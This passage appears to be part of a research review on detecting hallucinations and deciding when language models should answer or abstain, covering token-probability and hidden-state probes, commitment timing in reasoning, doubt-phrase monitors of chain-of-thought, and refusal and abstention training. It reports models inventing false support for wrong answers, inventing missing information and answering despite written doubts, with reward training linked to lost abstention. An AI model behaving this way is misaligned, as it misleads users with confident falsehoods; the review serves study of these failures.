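Token position can explain part of a confidence score's success. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested methods for detecting invented objects in image captions. An object's position in the caption worked about as well as established methods based on the model's internal signals for predicting whether the object was invented, even though position contains no information about the image. A score that drifts as text gets longer could therefore appear to measure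 doubt when it mostly measures position.

### The first invented token

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) measured the rise in certainty token by token. Snel and Oh used RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which annotators marked every passage that conflicts with the source text or adds baseless information. They recovered the token probabilities for responses by three Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B. Each model's responses contained 1,395 to 1,953 marked passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

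For each position within these passages, the researchers tested how well entropy distinguished tokens at that position from tokens outside the passages. The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token in all four models but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens, as the three-token example would lead us to expect. Within single responses, however, the first-token result varied widely, so the average does not guarantee that a monitor will catch a given error.

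Part of the 0.8 may also come from the comparison group. Most tokens outside the marked passages continue a phrase, while the first token of a name or date is uncertain even when the name or date is true. The score could therefore be separating the start of a phrase from its continuation, as well as false from true. Snel and Oh checked how token probabilities change with position in accurate text, but they counted positions from near the start of the response, which does not isolate the first token of a correct name.

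The first invented token may come hundreds of tokens into a response. This supports checking each new claim as it begins, which a single decision at the first decoding step cannot do.

### The commitment step

Yeom and colleagues studied the same moment in answers to factual questions. They had Qwen3.5-9B answer in complete sentences, marked by hand where each answer began, and aligned 500 responses at that commitment step. In one response, entropy was near zero except for two spikes, one at the choice of Britain and one at the choice of a person called Nicola.

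Average entropy peaked at the commitment step for both right and wrong answers, and the two groups overlapped substantially. This adds to the doubt about what the AUROC of 0.8 measures. Within individual responses, entropy was highest exactly at the commitment step only 20 per cent of the time, and within one step of it 32 per cent of the time, so a monitor can't reliably find the step by looking for the highest entropy.

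The main measure is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that begin an accepted form of the correct answer. This sum is about 0.50 in the Saint Basil's example. Two or more steps before the commitment step, it predicted correctness no better than chance. Its AUROC peaked at the commitment step and fell back to chance within a few steps. The probability of the token the model wrote had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62 throughout, with no peak.

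The measure that produces this sharp peak requires the correct answer, so no deployed system could use it. Its fall to chance after the peak is partly due to how it is defined. In "The capital of France is Paris", the probability of writing "Paris" straight after "The capital" is close to zero even if the model knows the answer, and it is close to zero again after "Paris" has been written. The result concerns token probabilities at particular positions and doesn't show that the hidden state has lost information.

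The paper also contradicts itself about the wrong answers in this experiment. The main text reports an average probability of 0.77 for the correct answer at the commitment step, but an appendix describes that probability as near zero at every step. The models nearly gave the right answer if the main text is correct, but probably didn't know it if the appendix is.

For short answers, averaging does less harm to a score that an operator can compute without knowing the correct answer. With the same model, the log-probability of the first token had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.806 for the average over the whole answer. Only the measure that requires the correct answer dropped sharply when averaged, from 0.887 to 0.738. These answers were one to three tokens long, so the average included few easy tokens.

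### Errors that begin correctly

The largest experiment by Yeom and colleagues used short answers, for which the commitment step is the first decoding step. Nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, each answered 3,000 questions. The researchers called an error a commitment failure if the model had put a probability of at least 0.2 on tokens that begin the correct answer. These failures made up 16 per cent of errors in the smallest models and 47 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. The share depends on the cutoff (for Llama-3.1-70B, 54 per cent at 0.1 and 37 per cent at 0.4), but it rose with model size at every cutoff they tried.

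In about a fifth of commitment failures, the model's first token did not begin any accepted form of the answer. In large models, few of these failures happened because probability was split between alternative spellings, as in the Saint Basil's example. When the researchers pooled equivalent tokens before choosing, they corrected only about 2 per cent of these failures in the two largest instruction-tuned models. More often, one wrong token had a higher probability than all forms of the correct answer combined. The average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in base models.

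In the other four fifths, the first token did begin the correct answer and the model went wrong afterwards, for example by writing "Adam Lambert" instead of "Adam Smith":

| Model | Errors | Commitment failures | Wrong first token | Right first token, wrong later | Last group as a share of all errors |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 | 81 | 372 | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 | 128 | 539 | 25% |
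| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 | 114 | 663 | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 | 84 | 317 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 | 178 | 479 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 | 170 | 610 | 37% |

This group is the strongest evidence in the study against deciding at the first step. The probability of "Adam" is the same whether the answer continues as Adam Smith or Adam Lambert. First-token confidence otherwise predicts errors in short answers well, but a system that relies on it will release both names. To avoid the wrong one, it would have to decline every answer that begins with "Adam", including the right ones.

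Waiting for one more token would expose some of these errors. When Qwen3.5-9B diverged from the correct answer at the second token, the entropy at that step averaged 1.72, compared with 0.20 when the second token still matched. But in the two largest models, 77 and 83 per cent of the late errors still matched an accepted answer after two tokens, and the average entropy at the second token was at most 0.10. For those answers, any sign of the error in the token probabilities would have to appear at the third token or later.

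The argument is weaker for a probe that reads the hidden state before the first token, because that state may already indicate which Adam the model is about to name, even though the probability of "Adam" does not. Yeom and colleagues interpret the low entropy at the second token as a sign that the model had settled on a whole phrase from the start. If so, a probe might detect that the phrase is wrong before the model generates it, but they did not test this.

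The 80 per cent figure may also be too high. One of the paper's examples of a late error is "New York Times" where the answer is "New York". That response contains the accepted answer, so it would pass the usual check for a match. It is unclear what the paper counted as wrong in this group, and some answers may have been right but in a form missing from the list of accepted answers.

### Defending an answer already given

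A model can make an early error worse by adding false support for it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. More than 95 per cent of responses began with "Yes" or "No". Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a model of this type can't solve large enough prime-number or flight problems in one step, so when it begins with "Yes" or "No" it commits to an answer before it could have worked it out. ChatGPT got 40 per cent right and GPT-4 got 17 per cent.

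The models then supported their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. When asked about such claims in new conversations, GPT-4 identified 87 per cent of its own as false, and ChatGPT identified 67 per cent. The researchers call this snowballing and attribute it to models being trained to continue text consistently. Sampling at higher temperatures barely reduced it. In a small number of cases, GPT-4 acknowledged a mistake and revised its answer.

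The recognition rates may be somewhat inflated, because the right reply to the decisive check was always "no", and a model that tends to say "no" would appear to recognise its errors. The error rates don't apply to ordinary factual questions, because the three kinds of question were chosen to be impossible or hard to answer in one step.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test on later models, including Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. A model chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and then chose again. In half of the trials it could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

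Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer if the advice agreed or was blank. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, which was unjustified because the answer came from the model's own probabilities and added no new evidence about the city. Some changes in the hidden condition were random variation from sampling twice, so 32.5 per cent overstates how often the model reconsidered for good reason.

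This experiment took place over two turns and explicitly invited the model to change its answer. Within a single response, models do sometimes switch from answering to abstaining. Such switches made up most of the rare disagreements between the first-step margin and the final response in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. But a designer who wants a late check should not expect the model to make one unprompted. Both studies suggest asking about the claim in a new conversation, or at least hiding the model's first answer. Criticising the answer instead is risky, because the models in the 2025 study gave too much weight to opposing advice.

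### What later hidden states contain

In Miftakhova and Zaytsev's comparison, probes usually did slightly better after generation than before it, which suggests that hidden states don't lose information as the answer grows. On multiple-choice questions, Yeom and colleagues found almost no gain for instruction-tuned models and an average gain of 0.030 for base models. The first answer token is the whole answer to these questions, so they can't be used to study how the hidden state changes when an answer goes wrong later.

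*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of answers that mix Hindi and English, notes that earlier work disagrees about whether the state before or after the answer is more informative. Results may differ partly because researchers read the later state at different points in the answer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites a finding that probes work much better on the exact tokens that state the answer. Locating those tokens requires knowing the correct answer, so the paper's method uses the last token of the first sentence, by which point models have often given their answer.

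*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) points out that the model computes later states from a context that increasingly consists of its own output. A later state therefore isn't simply an updated version of an earlier one. The paper also argues that the relevant information is spread over many tokens, so a probe that reads only the end of a long answer could miss some of it.

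In code, late states are the most informative. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes to predict whether programs by four open models would pass their tests. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic problems, while BigCodeBench has tasks that depend on software libraries, which Klassert presented with two kinds of prompt. The AUROCs, averaged over the four models, were:

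| Position of the hidden state | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench, short instructions | BigCodeBench, prompt like LiveCodeBench's |
|--|--|--|--|
| First token of the response | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| First token of the code | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Last token of the code | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Last token of the response | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

A probe on the last code token scores 0.03 to 0.06 higher on average than one on the first token of the response, so the signal does not always fade during generation. On LiveCodeBench, however, the first-token probe already had more than four fifths of the final advantage over chance.

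These averages may understate how much the later states add, because the overall AUROC mixes the ability to judge a problem's difficulty with the ability to tell good attempts at the same problem from bad ones. Klassert's data include several programs for each problem, and these probably begin in much the same way, so a probe on the first token must rely mainly on the problem's difficulty. A probe on the last token can also distinguish between the attempts, which a system must do when deciding whether to release a particular program.

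Using more tokens did not improve the predictions on LiveCodeBench. For all four models, a network that processed the hidden states of all code tokens in order did worse than using the best single position. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC was 0.903 with the last code token alone, 0.896 with a network that kept only low-entropy tokens, and 0.877 with one that kept only high-entropy tokens.

That result seems to conflict with *Code Is More Than Text*, where the few most uncertain tokens gave the best entropy score, but the two results concern different signals. At a predictable token such as a closing bracket, the entropy is close to zero and contains little information about the program. The hidden state at the same token can still summarise the code before it, including a mistake, so a probe can still work well where token probabilities are no longer useful.

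Hidden states also contain some information about where a program goes wrong. When Klassert gave a token-level probe only programs known to fail, its three most suspicious lines included a faulty one in 81 per cent of Qwen3-Coder's programs, compared with 59 per cent for a random order. The probe was much less useful on a mixture of working and failing programs, because faulty lines were rare and most of its warnings would have been false alarms.

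Once a program is finished, a system can run it for further evidence of whether it is correct. In *Code Is More Than Text*, the model wrote ten tests for each problem, and the share that its program passed served as a confidence score. The paper combined this score with token entropy and the agreement between several written plans. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a set of short Python tasks, the combination had an AUROC of 0.748. Removing token entropy lowered this to 0.746, while removing the tests lowered it to 0.617. A system that abstains at the first decoding step has no program to run, so it can't use the test score, the most useful of the three.

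## When the model reasons before it answers

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. This may take thousands of tokens. Whatever the question, the response usually opens with a marker for the start of the reasoning or a stock phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step", so the first-token probabilities indicate little about the answer. The answer becomes fixed later in the response, but researchers disagree about where, partly because they measure different things.

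### When the preference between answers settles

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, studied yes-or-no questions. At every token before the answer, they computed the probability that the model would write each answer next, in wording that fits the task, such as "Verdict: yes". If an answer has several wordings, they add up the probabilities. The model's preference is then

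δ = log P(yes | prefix) − log P(no | prefix).

At δ = 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at δ = 2 "yes" has 88 per cent of their combined probability. The researchers could not simply have the model continue from each prefix, because greedy decoding would reproduce the same response every time.

They call the model committed from the first token at which δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, provided that δ never favours the other answer afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the point where a program can extract the answer from the text.

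The main task was to determine whether the sum of four numbers is even. Qwen3-4B filled in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and the verdict. In variants of the task, the researchers changed the prompt or the answer words, or asked which of two sums is larger. They then repeated the experiment with stricter control of the output format.

| Task | Tokens before the answer, main run | Mean lead, main run | Mean lead, stricter run |
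|--|--|--|--|
| Even or odd | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, reworded prompt | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, other answer words | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparing two sums | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The model committed to an answer before the visible verdict in every task, but how long before depends heavily on the format. The main template makes the model write "even" or "odd" one line before the verdict, so a human reader can see the answer before the program detects it. A lead of three or four tokens is roughly the distance from that word to the verdict. In the stricter run, the model may have committed only when it wrote the answer in another form.

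When the model compared two sums in the main run, it committed to an answer after about five tokens, probably before it had written either sum. A glance at the numbers often shows which sum is larger, but changing any of the four numbers by one changes whether their total is even.

This kind of commitment doesn't imply correctness. Qwen got ten of the 64 comparisons wrong, and it had committed to eight of those wrong answers before writing them. Its preference switched an average of 5.5 times in these eight cases, compared with 0.7 times when it was right. Frequent switching might therefore indicate an error, but eight cases are too few to rely on.

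### Decodable and committed

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) uses a stricter definition of commitment. Three successive training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct added four- and six-digit numbers step by step. Dalton cut each chain of thought at its natural breaks, appended a cue for the final answer, and checked whether the model gave the correct sum. The model counts as committed from the first break where its answer is correct and stays correct at every later break.

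Halfway through the reasoning, between 0 and 19 per cent of attempts met this standard, depending on which checkpoint wrote the reasoning and which one answered. Four-fifths of the way through, the share was at most 44 per cent, and at the end it was between 40 and 84 per cent.

Partial reasoning also made the answers worse than no reasoning. On 100 additions of two- and four-digit numbers, two of the checkpoints got 98 and 99 right when they answered directly. When Dalton gave them two thirds of a chain of thought and then asked for the answer, they got between 17 and 22 right. With the complete chain, they got between 89 and 96 right. An unfinished calculation may make a partial result the most probable continuation, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had lost the answer.

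Dalton also trained linear probes on the hidden states. At the end of the prompt, the probes predicted whether a column would receive a carry with 71 to 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 per cent from always guessing the more common case. For the digits of the sum, accuracy was 23 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent from always guessing the most common digit. The probes could therefore decode some of the information needed to compute the answer at that point, but not the answer itself. This is only weak evidence that the hidden states did not contain the digits, because each probe was trained on fewer than 200 problems.

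The two studies use the same words for different things:

| | Decodable | Committed |
|--|--|--|
| *When Does a Language Model Commit?* | A linear readout of the hidden state recovers δ | The model prefers its eventual answer, right or wrong, and doesn't switch again |
| Dalton | A linear probe recovers a carry or a digit of the sum | The answer is correct if the experimenter asks for it now or at any later break |

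The two studies' results are compatible, although their definitions differ. A model that settles on a wrong sum would count as committed under the first definition but never under the second. Both studies find that the model commits fairly late when it has to calculate. In the even-or-odd task, it committed about 60 per cent of the way to the answer in the main run and 92 per cent in the stricter one.

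Longer reasoning seems to delay commitment further. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action a model preferred as it reasoned about what to do next. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, typically around the middle of the reasoning. In the shortest quarter of the traces, it settled at a median of 32 per cent of the way through, compared with 60 per cent in the longest quarter. Even when the model's confidence in its current choice exceeded 0.9, it later switched at least once in 9 per cent of cases. A monitor that acts as soon as the model is confident will therefore sometimes act on a choice that the model later drops.

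### What an answer probe detects

Other researchers have decoded the final answers to easy multiple-choice questions early in the reasoning, which suggests that the model has already decided. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) offer another explanation in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Just before a model writes the name of a candidate answer, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write that name. If the candidate is also the final answer, a probe will decode that answer whether or not the model has decided.

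They tested this on logic puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B solved correctly, using the hidden state just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate that the model was about to mention in 97 per cent of cases, against 23 per cent by chance. Another probe at the same token identified the final answer in only 22 per cent of cases, against 19 per cent by chance. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, accuracy for the final answer was still at chance. It rose to 39 per cent four tokens before and 86 per cent one token before.

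The result was the opposite for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The probe for the final answer beat a baseline of always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter mentioned beat it by only 23. Even before the reasoning had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe beat the baseline by 40 points.

Han and colleagues changed the model, task, probe and positions at the same time. They tried to separate the effects of these changes but failed because some probes did not train properly. One possible explanation is that many exam questions depend on a remembered fact, which is available from the start, while the puzzles have to be worked out.

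Reading the answer early is of limited use for abstention, which requires estimating whether the answer is right. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own wrong answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 12 per cent of the time.

### Predicting success from partial reasoning

Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained probes to predict correctness directly. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solved maths problems step by step, and the researchers selected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would be correct half the time. For comparison, they trained BERT, a small text classifier with no access to the hidden states. The accuracies were:

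| Model and problems | BERT, prompt only | Probe, before the first token | Probe, half the reasoning | Probe, 90% | Probe, all of it |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Llama, AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama, school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, AQuA (algebra) | 60.1% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 67.4% | 80.2% |
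| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 71.4% |

On average, the first 90 per cent of the reasoning improved the predictions by less than 2 points, and the last 10 per cent added another 4. Before the first token, the probe beat BERT by only about 4 points. Much of the early signal therefore probably reflects how hard the problem is, which is visible in its wording, as Seo and colleagues found for factual questions.

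The largest jump was for Mistral on AQuA. This is because when Mistral's result matched none of the options, it often wrote that the question must contain a mistake. BERT could also detect these remarks, and its accuracy rose from 60 to 72 per cent when given the full text.

A model's success can be predictable before it has the answer. Llama solved 38 of 100 AQuA problems without any reasoning, 37 when the researchers stopped it halfway through its reasoning and asked for the answer, and 59 when they stopped it just before the end. On Olympiad problems the figures were 19, 22 and 33. An early probe can therefore help a system give up on problems that look hopeless, but its prediction isn't a good reason to cut the reasoning short and answer.

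Models trained to reason at length often reach an answer, doubt it and try again. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) split such reasoning into segments that each end in an intermediate answer, and trained probes to predict whether that answer was correct. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC was 0.84 on competition maths and 0.67 on logic puzzles. On the maths problems, the probe also had a low average calibration error of 3 percentage points.

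Within a maths segment, the probe's accuracy rose as the answer approached, from about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through to about 69 per cent at the halfway point and 74 per cent near the end, with a peak of 79 per cent. Most segments follow earlier attempts at the same problem, which the probe can draw on, so these figures don't show how accurate it would be at the start of a response.

The researchers used the probe to stop the reasoning once an intermediate answer looked reliable, which cut token use by up to 24 per cent without lowering accuracy. A probe on the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama, which writes only short reasoning, did much worse on the same dataset. Training a model to reason at length may make the internal signs of error clearer, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

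### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

Such training has the opposite effect on behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets and measured how often models abstained on the unanswerable questions. They made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems. A small Llama model classified each response as an abstention or not, with 88 per cent accuracy on a human-labelled sample.

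One comparison, meant to isolate the effect of reasoning, paired two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were fine-tuned from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24 per cent on average, and it fell even on maths and science, the main subjects of the reasoning training. Raising the reasoning limit of s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its answers to answerable questions, but abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

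The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Treating every written doubt as an abstention produced more false alarms, especially with s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

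Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that abstention drops because training rewards correct final answers, which does not encourage a model to say that a question has no answer. Their tests of Tülu 3 support this. Its developers released a checkpoint from each training stage, and abstention fell at the stage that rewarded answers a program could verify.

A finished chain of thought can also override a correct answer. Dalton found ten addition problems that two checkpoints solved when they answered directly, but that the earlier checkpoint got wrong after reasoning. When Dalton gave both checkpoints that faulty reasoning, the earlier one gave the same wrong answer on all ten problems and the later one on seven. The probability of the final answer may then mostly reflect how well the answer agrees with the reasoning, which would make that probability a poor indicator of error.

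Newer models show a similar weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) tested six model families with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining than at answering. This contrast could overstate how much abstention the reasoning versions lost, because part of it may come from their answering more questions correctly.

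The models were told in the prompt that information might be missing and that they should stop as soon as they noticed, but they still wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. A comparison group of 83 people took about the same time on both kinds and recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models.

These paired comparisons all use open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the loss may be smaller in leading commercial systems. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) states that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed models. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is consistent with that claim, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model notices missing information.

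### Stopping when the doubts accumulate

A separate monitor can act on doubts that a model writes in its reasoning but omits from its final answer. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning about 400 maths problems with reasoning about the same problems with necessary information removed. From this they compiled a list of 102 phrases that signal doubt, such as "impossible to determine". Their monitor counts these phrases every 250 tokens and stops the reasoning if they are too frequent. The system can then abstain or ask the user for the missing detail.

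One of their two rules sets the threshold using only the model's reasoning on answerable questions. For each question, the operator divides the number of phrases by the number of tokens at every check and records the highest result. With 99 questions and a permitted false-stop rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the recorded values. The probability of stopping on a new answerable question is then at most 5 per cent if the question comes from the same source.

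The operator doesn't have to predict how users' questions will be defective. The monitor uses only the text of the reasoning, so it also works with models whose internal states are private. However, the guarantee only limits false stops. It doesn't limit wrong answers or ensure that the monitor catches any unanswerable questions, and the monitor will miss those questions if the model's written reasoning never expresses doubt.

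The other rule compares the number of phrases N after t tokens with the number to expect from answerable questions. If the gaps between phrases have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the monitor computes

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³).

Suppose μ and σ are both 200 tokens. After 2,000 tokens, the expected count is ten phrases, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the monitor makes 16 checks and the chance of a false stop across all of them is limited to 5 per cent, the cutoff for Z is about 2.7. The monitor would therefore stop the reasoning at nineteen phrases, where Z is 2.8, but not at eighteen, where Z is 2.5. The formula treats the gaps and the checks as independent, which Xie and colleagues accept as an approximation.

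They tested both rules on 12 reasoning models, with questions chosen to differ from the calibration questions. Stopping early made the models more efficient and more reliable, most clearly in maths.

### Which questions allow an early decision

When a question lacks necessary information, the evidence of the gap is in the prompt. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. The rest may be redundant, and it gives the model more chances to invent the missing detail. It is therefore reasonable to decide early whether to abstain, and Nguyen and colleagues' first-step classifier shows that a system can sometimes do so before any reasoning.

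Deciding early is also reasonable when the model only has to recall a single fact, because there is little to work out and confidence at the first answer token is already a fairly good guide to whether the answer is correct. It does miss some correct answers, since Sok and colleagues found that reasoning can recover facts that a model fails to recall at first.

When a model has to work out a problem, its early confidence can be useless for predicting its final answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* tests a simple rule that stops as soon as δ reaches 2 in either direction and the latest readings agree. On average, the rule stopped within the first token. On a task comparing two sums, the model's preference at that point matched its final answer 95 per cent of the time. On three even-or-odd tasks, it matched only 51 or 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance, even though the model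 already gave one answer at least 88 per cent of the probability.

The researchers then tuned the rule on some examples from the stricter run and tested it on others. For the even-or-odd tasks, the tuned rules made their predictions at least 65 per cent of the way through the template and predicted the eventual answer with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy.

Before the model starts reasoning, a system can estimate how difficult the problem is, but not whether this particular attempt will fail. Abstaining at the first step therefore makes sense only if the estimated chance of success is too low to justify a full attempt.

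## Training the decision into the model or leaving it outside

A developer can train a model to indicate at the first decoding step whether it will answer or abstain. Alternatively, the developer can train the model only to answer and use a separate score to decide which answers to show the user.

### A token for the decision

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) added two tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 3 8B, one for refusing and one for responding. They placed the matching token at the start of every response in the fine-tuning data, then trained the model as usual to predict each token from the ones before it. The model therefore learns to begin each response with one of these tokens, and an operator can read the probability of a refusal after one pass over the prompt.

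The operator chooses a threshold T, and the system writes the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds T. The model then usually refuses, because refusals followed that token in training. If the two new tokens hold nearly all the probability, this is equivalent to a cutoff of log((1 − T)/T) on the commit-abstain margin. With T at 0.2, the system writes the refusal token whenever the margin is below 1.39. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. The model replies that H. G. Wells wrote it when the threshold is low, but says that Orwell wrote it in 1952 when the threshold is high.

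Without such a token, a developer who wants a different refusal rate has to retrain the model with more or fewer refusals in the data. The researchers also tried a separate token for each of five kinds of refusal, which lets an operator suppress one kind and keep the rest. Their training data had about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples, which look like questions the model should refuse but have good answers. When the contrast examples were included, the model with the token had a better trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals than a model trained on the same data without the token.

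However, the labels in these data depend only on the question, so they would be the same for any model. The token's probability estimates whether a prompt resembles those that the dataset's creators wanted refused. It isn't the probability of an error, so an operator can't derive T from Chow's rule and has to find it by trial.

In another 2024 study, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues added a single "I don't know" token and trained models to shift probability onto it wherever they predicted the next token wrongly. The training target splits the probability between the correct token and the new one, and the new token's share grows as the correct token's probability falls further below that of the model's first choice. An operator can set a threshold on this token's probability in the same way, at the first step or any later one.

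### Learning how much evidence is enough

In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model must answer by combining several facts from supplied passages. They paired each question with four contexts: one that doesn't support the answer, one missing a needed fact, one with just enough evidence, and one with that same evidence plus extra text. The model should abstain on the first two and answer on the other two.

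Their score compares the first token of the correct answer with an abstention token:

s = log p(first answer token) − log p(abstention token).

They also allow a version that uses several answer tokens. Ordinary training on the desired outputs pushes s in the right direction for each context separately. To make the switch happen in the right place, they add a penalty that links neighbouring contexts:

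max(0, s₁ + m) + max(0, m − s₂),

where s₁ is the score with a fact missing, s₂ the score with just enough evidence, and m a chosen margin. With m = 1, scores of −0.5 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, although both already have the right sign. The penalty disappears only when s₁ is at most −1 and s₂ at least 1. Further terms keep the score low on all insufficient contexts, limit how far it falls when extra text arrives, and protect ordinary answerable questions from a drift towards abstention.

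The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,400 questions, each with its four contexts. The main baseline used the same questions and an abstention token but had no penalty linking the contexts:

| | With linked contexts | Abstention token only | Trained only to answer |
|--|--|--|--|
| Abstains on insufficient contexts | 93.4% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Favours the answer once the evidence is sufficient | 83.3% | 93.0% | 100% |
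| First favours the answer at exactly that point | 80.7% | 78.1% | 0% |
| Unsupported answers to other unanswerable questions | 9.5% | 10.1% | 77.8% |
| Word overlap with correct answers (F1), ordinary questions | 0.584 | 0.590 | 0.660 |

Both abstention methods are far better than training on answers alone, but the difference between them is small. The baseline favoured the answer too early on about 15 per cent of questions (93.0 minus 78.1), compared with 3 per cent for the new method. But the new method also more often failed to answer when it had enough evidence, so much of the difference could come from a stricter threshold. Sato and colleagues don't compare the two at matched coverage, and they trained only one model, once. The score also leaves out wrong answers, so it can be negative even when a wrong answer is more probable than abstaining.

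Training a model to produce an abstention token achieves nothing if the output format excludes that token. Developers often restrict a model that calls software tools to a fixed list of tool names, and a list without "None" makes abstention impossible. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, kept "None" on the list and still found that the restriction reduced correct abstentions in four of six combinations of model and language. The largest drop was for Qwen3-0.6B in English, where the share of correct abstentions fell from 65.0 to 35.5 per cent, while correct tool choices rose from 26.0 to 43.0 per cent. The restriction made unreadable outputs usable, but it also made the model more likely to call a tool. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size for larger ones.

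### Why safety refusals need a second chance

Jain and colleagues include harmful requests among their five kinds of refusal, so one mechanism handles both harm and missing information. But the timing of the decision matters differently for harm, because a safety refusal that depends only on the first few tokens has no backup if that decision is wrong. The remedy is to also train models on responses that begin harmfully, then break off and decline, so that they learn to refuse from many prefixes instead of only from the prompt.

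A request's harmfulness is usually clear from the request itself, so a model that stops partway through a harmful response is correcting a decision it could have made at the start. When a model lacks the knowledge to solve a problem, however, there may not be enough evidence to justify abstaining until it has begun working on the problem.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests and training it to say "I don't know" also require different data. A harmful request stays harmful when the model improves, so developers can reuse its label. But Zhang and colleagues point out that "I don't know" labels are specific to the version of the model that produced them.

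### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels. The model generates several responses to each question, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. TruthRL, for example, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5.

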